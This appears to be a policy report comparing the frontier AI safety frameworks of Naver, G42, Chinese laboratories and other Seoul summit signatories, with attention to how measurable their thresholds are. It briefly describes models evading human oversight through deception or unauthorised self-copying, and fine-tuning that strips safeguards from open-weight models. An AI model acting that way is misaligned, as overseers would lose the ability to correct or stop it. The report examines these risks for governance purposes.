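# Frontier safety commitments and risk frameworks of Naver, Samsung and other Asian technology firms

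## What the companies promised in Seoul, and how to recognise a threshold

In frontier safety commitments, AI developers decide in advance how dangerous a model may become before they hold it back. Sixteen companies agreed to the main set, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the first day of an intergovernmental AI summit in Seoul. Two of the companies were Korean. Naver runs the country's largest search engine and trains its own language models, and Samsung Electronics makes phones, appliances and chips. Every signatory promised to publish a document, now usually called a frontier safety framework, that names the severe risks its models could pose, sets limits for those risks and explains what the company does when a model reaches a limit.

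Naver and Samsung have since each published a document on AI safety. Several other Korean firms signed only a milder pledge, and the large Japanese and Indian firms signed neither that pledge nor the Seoul text. Many of them have their own AI policies, though these are often concerned more with the safety of products and services than with catastrophe. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, has made artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, its corporate goal and wants to reach it as fast as it can. Whether any of these firms has set a limit on dangerous models depends on what counts as a limit. The Seoul text is the obvious place to look for a standard, because Naver and Samsung signed it.

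### The eight paragraphs

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025. They may change their approach as the science develops if they tell the public and give their reasons, so a company can rewrite a limit without breaching the text. The requirement to explain changes is relevant to Naver, which published one framework in June 2024 and another in July 2026.

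The companies also affirmed a list of good practices, separate from the limits in the numbered paragraphs. They would attack their own models to find faults (red-teaming), guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, encourage outsiders to report flaws, and help users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

In Paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models throughout each model's life, always before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They will consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They will also consider, as appropriate, results from outside evaluators and governments.

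Paragraph II contains the central promise, that each company will set out thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The company will check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it has come. It will take advice from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate (South Korea's, for Naver and Samsung). Its thresholds should fit the international agreements that government has joined. The company will also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. A threshold may be based on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting of use or something else. But the text ends with a condition that a general promise to act with care does not meet: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

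In paragraph III, the companies promise to explain how they will identify and apply mitigations, the measures that keep a risk below its threshold. Examples include changing how a system behaves and securing the weights of unreleased models.

Under Paragraph IV, a company must set out in advance what it will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that mitigation would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve this, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment covers building a model as well as releasing it, so a company that promises only to delay a launch has promised less than the Seoul text requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such rules as if-then commitments, in which a specific response follows if a model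 reaches a predefined level of capability. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and nobody outside it can veto that decision.

The other four paragraphs support these. Under V the companies keep investing in their ability to do all this and follow emerging standards. Under VI they assign roles, responsibilities and resources, and keep reviewing their internal governance. Under VII they report publicly on how they carry out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under VIII they explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the models, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company can comply by explaining that no outsider takes part.

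The signatories did not define "severe". The nearest thing to a definition came a day later, when ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers gave two examples of severe risk. One was a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, and the other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work with companies on common thresholds before the Paris summit. The governments of Korea, Japan and India all joined the statement and so accepted this account of severe risk.

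The companies defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every reference to a model in the commitments means a model of that kind. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an earlier version of the definition said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the frontier moves as models improve, so a model that qualified in May 2024 can drop out of the definition a year later without changing. A company whose systems trail the leaders can therefore argue that paragraphs I to VIII do not yet apply to anything it makes. The promise to publish a framework is harder to avoid, because the named organisations made it without that condition, though a sceptic would object that a company should not have to publish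 a framework for models it does not build.

### Who signed

The UK Government's same-day press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names the first sixteen signatories. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported that four more joined just before the Paris summit.

| Home country | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
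|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |

In June 2026, the UK Government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), still gave 7 February 2025 as the date of its last update. It lists twenty companies, of which Naver and Samsung are the only Korean ones and none are Japanese or Indian. SoftBank, LG, Kakao, KT and SK Telecom are not on the list.

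### The softer pledge of the next day

A second document is easy to confuse with the first because the same summit produced both within a day. On 22 May 2024, fourteen companies announced the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024) at a side event called the AI Global Forum. Six were Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The others were Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, and Cisco joined that August. Naver and Samsung signed both documents, while the other four Korean companies signed only the pledge.

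The pledge has three parts. In the first, on responsible development, the companies commit to internal governance and risk-management policies for finding and evaluating vulnerabilities, feeding evaluation results back into the model's life cycle, and monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They also commit to work on ways to mark AI-generated content, such as watermarks, and to act against its use for disinformation. In the second, they promise to keep investing in advanced models, help startups and smaller firms, bring AI into traditional industries and train people. The third covers sharing the benefits through access to computing and data, services for socially vulnerable groups, and products suited to local cultures. Lee Jong-ho, then Korea's minister of science and ICT, called the pledge "a voluntary commitment" to responsible AI development and benefit-sharing, according to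 The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024).

The first part contains real duties, and a company could build a decent testing programme on it. But the pledge does not use the word "threshold", promise to withhold a model or set a date for publishing anything, and it qualifies its main promises on evaluation with "where appropriate". Its one link to the stricter text is a sentence in which the companies "recognize" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a United Nations resolution and the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process (the G7's initiative on advanced AI), and promise to work for responsible development in line with these initiatives. Someone could cite that sentence to hold LG or Kakao to the Seoul thresholds, but the argument would be weak, because the drafters would hardly have needed two lists of signatories if they had meant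 the pledge to carry the duties of the day before.

### Two vocabularies

The two texts belong to two ways of talking about AI safety, and most company documents mix them. Catastrophic-risk language concerns harm on the scale of mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or the loss of human control over AI. Two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, put figures on the scale. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, summarise them, a catastrophic risk is one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. An invented rule in this language might run:

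> If an outside laboratory finds that the model helps more than one in ten untrained volunteers plan the production of a nerve agent, the company will not release the model and will stop training it until new safeguards bring the figure below one in a hundred.

Responsible-AI language is the vocabulary of fairness, transparency, privacy, accountability and legal compliance in AI products. An invented rule of this sort:

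> Before launch, the product team will confirm that the hiring assistant shortlists women and men at rates within five percentage points of each other, and will tell applicants that software has read their applications.

The second rule is as precise as the first, with a number, a test and a condition for launch. But the two guard against different harms, and one restrains a product while the other restrains a model, whatever anyone builds on it. A company can also write at length about losing control of AI without setting any limit, so a document's vocabulary only partly shows whether it sets a threshold.

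Single words are even less conclusive. The Ministerial Statement lists "meaningful human oversight" among general principles, alongside privacy and data protection, and three paragraphs later it discusses models that might escape human oversight by deception. A company that promises "human oversight" may mean that a clerk reviews the chatbot's refunds, or that engineers can shut down a system that resists them. Signatories of the stricter text mixed the two kinds of concern on the day they signed it. In the press release, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, listed disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop as pressing concerns, but did not mention weapons.

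The computer scientist Andrew Ng made a serious case for focusing on products in Seoul, minutes after the companies announced the pledge. Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reports his argument that governments should regulate applications and not the technology itself, because the same technology yields medical devices and political deepfakes, and the task is to tell good uses from bad. A company can apply the same reasoning and assign its safety staff to its products. The counterargument is that some dangers arise before there is any application to inspect. Koessler and her co-authors trace the largest risks to a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a big training run or release a model. Once a company has published a model's weights, strangers can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards,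 and rules about the company's own services don't cover what they do with it.

### What a threshold looks like

Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Anyone with the training records can apply such a threshold early, but training compute is a poor guide to danger, and the researchers would use it only as a first filter. A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, and a risk threshold is defined directly by how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much.

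Older industries use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. The equivalent for AI might be a limit, in percentage points, on how much a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

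Anterola and colleagues try to supply the arithmetic. For each route by which someone could do harm, they take

E[H] = N × P × h

where E[H] is the expected harm in a year, N the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, that 1 per cent succeed and that each success costs a million dollars. The expected harm is 100 million dollars. If a new model lifts the success rate to 1.5 per cent, the figure becomes 150 million, and the extra 50 million is the model's contribution. The calculation then allows for the manner of release. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access as less, and freely downloadable weights can count as more. A company could set its threshold as a ceiling on the result.

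No one can yet estimate the terms with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and they find the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any figure. Koessler and colleagues worry that a company that must stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. They advise using risk thresholds to work out where capability thresholds should lie, then making decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. That seems right for now, and it means a company can have a genuine threshold without publishing a probability of disaster, as long as it clearly describes a dangerous ability and ties that description to a test.

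Even the leading developers' thresholds are not always clear. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set a "High" level for cyber risk, which a model reaches if, among other things, it automates entire operations "against reasonably hardened targets". Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a model crosses the threshold when it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow, so a model could cross the first and not the second. Anthropic, which had put off setting a cyber threshold, dropped the category from its policy in February 2026. Anterola and colleagues also object that companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling, Murray and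 colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and came to much the same view, finding that the wording is often too vague to establish whether a company has kept its word.

It is fairer, then, to judge Naver and Samsung against typical published policies than against an ideal that nobody meets. METR, a research nonprofit that keeps an index of these policies, compared twelve of them, including Naver's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve contain some accountability mechanism. By the counts that Anterola and colleagues take from METR's work, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Companies seem to find it easier to assign responsibility than to set thresholds or conditions for halting.

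### Five questions for a company document

The Seoul text and the difficulties with existing thresholds suggest five questions to ask of any company that has published an AI safety policy.

1. Does the company name a catastrophic risk? Mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system) all count. "Misuse" and "harmful content" do not, unless the company spells out a harm on that scale.

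2. Does it state a measurable threshold? Two competent people with the same evidence in front of them should agree on whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind's cyber wording is a borderline case, because so much turns on "sufficient" and "severe". A list of worrying topics is not a threshold.

3. Does it name the test that shows whether a model has reached the threshold? The test may be a published benchmark, an exercise with human volunteers or a simulated attack on a network. If the company keeps the test to itself, outsiders have to take the answer on trust.

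4. Does it say when development or release stops? A rule that sends riskier models to more senior people falls short of this. Nvidia's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lays it out, grades models from MR1 to MR5, and at the top grade a detailed risk assessment needs the approval of an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. That tells an employee whose signature to get. It does not, by itself, tell anyone which models the committee must refuse.

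5. Does it say who decides, and who checks? The invented rule about nerve agents does well on the first four questions and fails half of this one: an outside laboratory runs the test, but nothing in the rule determines who at the company reads the result, or who could overrule an executive in a hurry to launch.

For the Seoul AI Business Pledge, the answer to the first four questions is no. The answer to the fifth is partly yes, because signatories promise internal governance and will consider, where appropriate, evaluations from bodies such as a government AI safety institute.

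## Naver's 2024 framework: loss of control and weapons misuse as company risks

Naver published a safety framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Seoul commitments and almost eight months before their deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework* described it as the first attempt of its kind in South Korea. The nine-page *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), which the company now calls ASF Beta, is based on the view that a national technology company should plan for catastrophe as well as for faulty products. Naver's existing ethics principles, from 2021, and internal ethics consultation, from 2022, dealt with issues such as discrimination, privacy and harm to users.

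In the Korean text, Naver argues that because society worries about humans losing control of advanced systems, the company should keep checking for this risk against a fixed standard. Naver does not claim that a disaster is likely, and a developer who thinks the danger is remote can still accept the argument.

The other motive is commercial. Naver wants to build "sovereign AI" with governments abroad, meaning models that a country develops with its own infrastructure and data. Chief executive Choi Soo-yeon said in Naver's press release that the company's language model, HyperCLOVA X, had shown that culture and geopolitics affect AI's safety as well as its performance. A further reason, which Naver does not state, is that a country relying on a model built at home needs the home developer to test its safety, whereas a country that imports a model can rely on the foreign developer's tests.

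### Two risks, in two languages

The first risk is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The Korean text keeps that English phrase in brackets and explains it as a grave risk that people will no longer be able to influence AI systems. Naver excludes today's automation from the definition.

The phrase had already appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a January 2024 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording of the question, between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents put it above 10 per cent. One version asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome. That version treats loss of control as a cause of disempowerment, whereas Naver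 defines loss of control by that result. Naver's definition makes the risk hard to test for, because no laboratory can observe humanity's disempowerment before it happens. A company needs earlier signs, such as the deception and self-copying that ministers had named in Seoul, and Naver lists none.

The second risk is misuse, which Naver defines in English as using AI systems to develop hazardous biochemical weapons or in other ways that go against their original purpose. The second half of that definition is very broad and covers anything from making a nerve agent to running a spam campaign.

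The Korean text is milder on both risks. It describes the development of biochemical substances as an area that worries society, but doesn't mention weapons. Naver's English press release and Asia Business Daily's report, both from the day of the launch, also refer to biochemical materials or substances. Naver's English web version of 7 August 2024 does mention weapons. On loss of control, the English text says that systems could "spiral out of human control" at their present pace and that Naver takes the risk seriously. The Korean text says that the risk does not rise steadily with performance, and that some people think it could arise in highly advanced systems. Foreign assessors are likely to work from the stronger English version. METR, for instance, records "biochemical weaponization" as Naver's example of misuse.

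### The risk assessment scale

Naver handles loss of control with its AI risk assessment scale. The scale sorts AI systems into three classes by technical level rather than danger, and determines how often Naver assesses each class.

| Class | Naver's description | When Naver assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale AI | Very large AI systems | No set cycle |
| Frontier AI | The highest capabilities that exist now or will in the next few years | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold |
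| Future AI | Systems that do not yet exist | To be decided when their capabilities are clearer |

It is unclear which class Naver's own model belongs to. In the framework, Naver describes its Korean-centred language model as hyperscale, which would mean no regular assessment. Two months later, in the blog post *NAVER's approach to AI safety* (19 August 2024), Naver called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and the world's third hyperscale generative model in the same sentence. If HyperCLOVA X is a frontier model, Naver has committed to assessing it every quarter.

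The sixfold rule is meant to catch sudden progress between the quarterly dates. "Six times the performance" has no agreed meaning for a language model, so Naver suggests using the amount of training compute as an indicator, because larger models usually perform better. Training compute can be measured, but it doesn't capture improvements from better data or algorithms.

How often would the rule apply? Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the field, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the time t in years for a sixfold rise follows from

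5^t = 6, so t = ln 6 / ln 5 ≈ 1.11 years, or a little over 13 months.

Suppose Naver assesses a frontier model trained with 10^24 FLOP on 1 January, and the training compute of its newest model then follows the trend exactly. It reaches about 1.5 × 10^24 by April, 2.2 × 10^24 by July, 3.3 × 10^24 by October and 5 × 10^24 by the following January. By then Naver has carried out four more scheduled assessments. Compute passes 6 × 10^24 in mid-February, and the sixfold rule adds an extra assessment about seven weeks before the next scheduled one.

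That calculation keeps the first model as the baseline. Naver does not specify a baseline, and if each quarterly assessment sets a new one, compute would have to grow sixfold within three months, or 1,296-fold (6^4) a year. On either reading, the three-month interval would trigger nearly all assessments.

Real developers add compute in jumps, so the rule matters slightly more in practice. At the same average rate, a company that trained one large model every two years would multiply its compute by 25 in a single step. The rule would then require an immediate assessment, but this would be at most three months earlier than without the rule.

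The same two numbers appear in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose first version came out in May 2024, a month before Naver's. Google aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts algorithmic progress, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It first described capability levels at which a model could become dangerous, then planned early-warning tests that a model would pass before it came within one interval of such a level, so that no model could reach that level undetected between two rounds of testing. Naver adopted a similar interval without describing any such level, so there is no way to tell whether three months is too long or shorter than necessary.

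### The risk assessment matrix

For misuse, Naver uses a different tool, a matrix that classifies systems by purpose (general or special, such as biochemistry) and by need for safety guardrails (low or high).

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Low risk: deploy, then monitor | Risk identified: withhold until further safety measures are in place |
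| Special purpose | Risk identified: open only to authorised users | High risk: do not deploy |

The bottom right-hand cell is the firmest commitment in the framework. It has no exception for commercial need and no provision for releasing the system later with better safeguards. Naver weakens it slightly in the surrounding text by saying such cases may exist "in theory". The press release was softer still and described Naver as holding back any system with a high need for safety measures, whatever its purpose, until further work had reduced the risk.

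Deciding which cell a system belongs in is difficult. If Naver built a model to help chemists design industrial compounds, its purpose would count as special. Naver would then restrict it to authorised users if the need for guardrails was low, and would not deploy it if the need was high. To assess that need, Naver says several departments work together to identify risks and estimate their probability over the system's life. But it gives no probability or other measure that separates low from high, so two teams with the same evidence could disagree about whether to license the model to laboratories or cancel the launch.

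Naver's "do not deploy" outcome applies only to special-purpose systems, although the Seoul commitments concern general-purpose models. HyperCLOVA X is a general-purpose system, so even if it could explain how to make a nerve agent, the strictest outcome would be a delay until Naver had added safeguards. Naver promises to keep special-use capabilities out of reach in general products, which is a reasonable approach for an online chatbot, whose owner can filter requests and withdraw access. However, this approach depends on the safeguards working, and Naver does not specify how well they must work before the delay ends.

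### From working level to the board

Naver set out three steps for decisions about these risks. The Future AI Center brings departments together to discuss risks at the working level. A risk management working group then decides which issues to report to the board, whose risk management committee makes the final decision.

Naver created the Future AI Center on 1 January 2024, with Ha Jung-woo at its head and a team of about 100, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Establishes AI Safety Research Organization Directly Under CEO Choi Su-yeon*. The center reported directly to the chief executive and was responsible for both advancing Naver's AI technology and making it safer, so the people who first discussed a model's dangers also had a stake in its progress.

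Giving the board the final decision is a strength, because directors can overrule a product manager who wants to launch on time. But directors can act only on the issues the working group chooses to send them, and Naver does not specify any findings the group must pass on, such as an assessment that places a system in the "do not deploy" cell.

### The five questions

Naver's framework names two catastrophic risks, loss of control and weapons misuse. On loss of control, it went further than Google's first framework, published a month earlier, which covered the misuse of highly autonomous models but left systems that act against people of their own accord to future work. Naver's emphasis soon changed. Its August blog post gave disinformation and scams as examples of misuse, and described people losing control by handing too many decisions to AI. Its remedy for excessive reliance on AI was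 training courses for users.

Naver states no measurable threshold for either risk. The first version of Google's framework had a rough one, under which a model reaches the first biosecurity level if it can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. "Significantly" is open to interpretation, but an evaluator could design an experiment to test for this, which is not possible with Naver's "high need for safety guardrails". Naver's sixfold rule includes a number, but it only determines when Naver will carry out an evaluation.

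Naver also names no test for loss of control or for help with weapons, and the testing it describes concerns other harms. In April 2024, it held a public challenge in which participants tried to make language models misbehave in seven areas, including bias, disinformation, illegal content and cyberattacks. The August post mentions regular testing in 14 areas, including hate speech, violence, factual errors and copyright. Naver also applied three Korean datasets from its own research (SQuARe, KoSBi and KoBBQ) to HyperCLOVA X, as part of its work on safety in a Korean social context. This Korean work is useful, and a foreign laboratory would probably do it worse, but none of Naver's described testing would show whether a model could evade its operators or help an amateur make a pathogen.

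Naver only partly answers the fourth question, when development or release stops. It gives a case in which it will not deploy a system, but the matrix covers only misuse. If a quarterly assessment found signs that a model was escaping control, the framework would not require Naver to take any specific action. Naver also does not promise to stop developing a dangerous model, although the Seoul text requires that promise. METR therefore lists Naver among the companies with conditions for halting deployment, but not development.

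Naver's board makes the decisions, and no outsider has a defined role in checking the assessments. Naver lists partnerships with Seoul National University and KAIST, a science and technology university, but these are research collaborations, and they don't make either university responsible for reviewing assessments.

Naver appears not to have published any quarterly assessment results. If HyperCLOVA X counted as frontier AI from the start, eight assessments would have been due before July 2026, when the company issued its second framework. Neither Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) nor its web page on AI safety mentions them. The company may have carried them out and kept the results private, since ASF Beta does not promise to publish them. It may also have decided that its model was hyperscale rather than frontier AI and needed no assessment.

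## Signatories in the Gulf and China: who published thresholds and who did not

METR credits nine companies with capability thresholds. Eight are American or belong to American groups, and the ninth is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as Naver. Naver's framework has no measurable threshold. Firms outside the United States may lack the specialists to write one, but G42's example suggests that a company can do so without belonging to an American group.

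### G42's two thresholds

G42 launched its Frontier AI Safety Framework days before the Paris deadline, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) reported on 6 February. The company started with a list of dangers that included autonomous operations in specialised fields. It narrowed the list to biological threats and offensive cybersecurity with help from METR and from SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI developers manage risk.

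G42 chose which dangers its thresholds would cover by their potential impact and by how feasibly it could measure and monitor them. This favours dangers for which tests already exist. The resulting thresholds are usable, but they leave out loss of control, which Naver put first. Stelling and colleagues point out that they also omit chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that automates AI research. G42 may later add thresholds for autonomous operation and for manipulating people on a large scale.

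| | Biological threats | Offensive cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model enables someone "with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon, or helps to design new weapons with much greater potential for damage | The model automates "powerful" cyberattacks, whether or not the targets are secured, and the damage could be "critical" |
| Preliminary tests | Public biology benchmarks (LAB-Bench, WMDP-Bio); for models trained on DNA, proteins or molecules, comparison with new research | Public benchmarks (Cybench, eyeballvul) |
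| In-depth tests | Questions about weapons development, scored against experts; attempts to design harmful substances; safe laboratory trials with and without the model | Attempts to exploit secured targets in a safe environment |

G42's biological threshold is better than its cyber threshold. It specifies who the user is, so an evaluator can recruit people who fit the description, give half of them the model and compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory procedure. G42 describes this trial as one of its more ambitious options. It also applies the threshold to specialised biology models, which the Seoul text does not cover because it focuses on general-purpose models. The cyber threshold depends on the words "powerful" and "critical", which G42 does not define.

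G42 gives no cutoff for either threshold. It does not specify what accuracy on WMDP-Bio would be a concern, or how much better the volunteers with the model must do, so Stelling and colleagues gave it only 10 per cent on quantitative thresholds. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped G42 choose its risks, but the low mark does not suggest favouritism towards a client.

### What happens at a threshold

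G42 has one scale of safeguards for products in use and another for protecting model weights from theft. The measures below come from G42's summary of the framework on its website, and the aims come from the framework itself.

| Level | Safeguards in deployment | Security of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No special measures; open-source release is possible |
| 2 | Real-time monitoring, prompt filtering and detection of unusual behaviour, so that even a determined user cannot reliably obtain weapons advice | Access controls and simulated attacks, so that theft is highly unlikely |
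| 3 | Red-teaming, adversarial testing and phased rollouts | Encryption and access that needs several people's approval, to resist thieves with state support |
| 4 | Maximum safety protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum measures, again to resist thieves with state support |

Either threshold requires level 2 safeguards on both scales, and G42 must have them ready before a model reaches the threshold. If G42 cannot meet the deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment. If it cannot meet the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities.

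Suppose G42's tests suggest that its next model will let beginners make real progress towards producing a pathogen, and testers keep getting round the company's filters. G42 must then restrict deployment, perhaps to a few vetted laboratories, but it may keep making the model more capable as long as the weights are secure against theft. If a simulated attack shows that an intruder could copy the weights, G42 must pause development.

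The Seoul text makes further development depend on all remaining risk, whereas G42's rule is narrower. That rule makes sense for the two dangers it covers, because a criminal needs access to the model to misuse it. If G42 ever added loss of control to those dangers, it would need a different rule for stopping development, because protecting the weights from outsiders does not stop a model from evading its own operators.

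Nothing yet triggers levels 3 and 4. When a model reaches one of the current thresholds, G42 promises to update the framework with a more advanced threshold and stronger safeguards. The company would then set the next threshold just when it had a valuable new model to release. Stelling and colleagues also object that G42 gives no reason in advance to think the later safeguards would be sufficient.

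G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance, safety protocols and incident response. According to Aletihad, an Emirati news outlet, its four members are Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who leads it; Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk; Martin Edelman, the general counsel; and Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI. All four hold posts at G42, but the company's press release on PR Newswire also promised annual external reviews, along with internal audits and a transparency report. An annual review could easily miss a model that G42 trains and launches between reviews, but Naver's 2024 framework gives outsiders no defined role.

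On the five questions, G42 names catastrophic risks and the tests for them, ties a pause in development to a specific failure, and says who is responsible. Its thresholds are only partly measurable. METR, which had advised on the document, finds that it contains all nine elements METR looks for in such policies, while Naver's contains five. Other developers could also get expert help, since METR offers them support and has written an example framework for companies whose models are not yet at the frontier.

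### Four signatories without a framework

In December 2025, ten months after the Paris deadline, METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed four Asian signatories as having published none: the Chinese language model developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi. Two Western companies, Inflection AI and Mistral AI, were on the same list.

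The Technology Innovation Institute is the most useful comparison for G42. Both are in Abu Dhabi and signed on the first day, but only G42 had published a framework. Their government can't explain the difference, though the institute's work as a research centre might. MiniMax and 01.AI had little time to publish because they signed only days before the deadline, but Nvidia joined on the same day and had published a framework by December.

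### Chinese commitments and red lines

China's AI Industry Alliance issued its own safety commitments in December 2024. An earlier version of METR's index pointed readers to an article from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how closely these commitments mirror the Seoul text. The article's title names DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer that never signed in Seoul, so the domestic commitments appear to have reached companies outside the Seoul agreement. As with the Seoul commitments, outsiders cannot check whether a company keeps to its limits until it publishes them.

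The Chinese state also publishes its own account of AI risks. A national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, which pairs specific risks with technical countermeasures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A third version followed a year later, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke of "loss of control" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically, but doubts that China's leaders use the term as AI safety researchers do. A Chinese company may reasonably expect its government to set the limits, so not publishing thresholds is weaker evidence of indifference than it would be in a country that leaves the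 limits to developers.

The closest Chinese counterpart to a company framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI published in 2025, with a second version in July 2026. Its thresholds are red lines, which mark outcomes the two organisations consider unacceptable, and yellow lines, which give early warning that a model is approaching one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an earlier roadmap for trustworthy AI, presents the yellow line as a complement to policies like Anthropic's, with only basic testing needed below the line and more rigorous assurance above it. The red lines in the second version cover cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, a wider range than G42's.

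The laboratory has also tested models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed leading models in seven areas of risk and found none that crossed a red line. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 in a paper of the same title. By August, Concordia AI, which runs a separate monitoring platform, had reported that multiple models had crossed a key threshold there, so the reassuring results of 2025 may be out of date.

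These tests show that Chinese researchers can write thresholds specific enough to apply. But neither the laboratory nor Concordia can block another developer's release, so the tests are not evidence that any company will stop at a threshold.

### Zhipu and the problem of open weights

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, has since come closer to a framework of its own. Three of its staff worked with five people from Concordia on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which is a companion to the Shanghai framework and covers models whose weights anyone can download. It makes recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not pledge in it to follow them.

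Tse and colleagues adopt the Shanghai red and yellow lines and sort models into three zones. A developer may publish the full weights of a green-zone model. It should release a yellow-zone model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or offer the model online while evaluating whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, release is "suspended or postponed whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines", pending re-evaluation.

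Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should reach a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, partly because a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for people who couldn't have done so themselves. They cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They therefore want developers to attack their own models with such fine-tuning before release, and to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it. Removing hazardous material from the training data seems more durable to them, although a user can still supply the missing information later.

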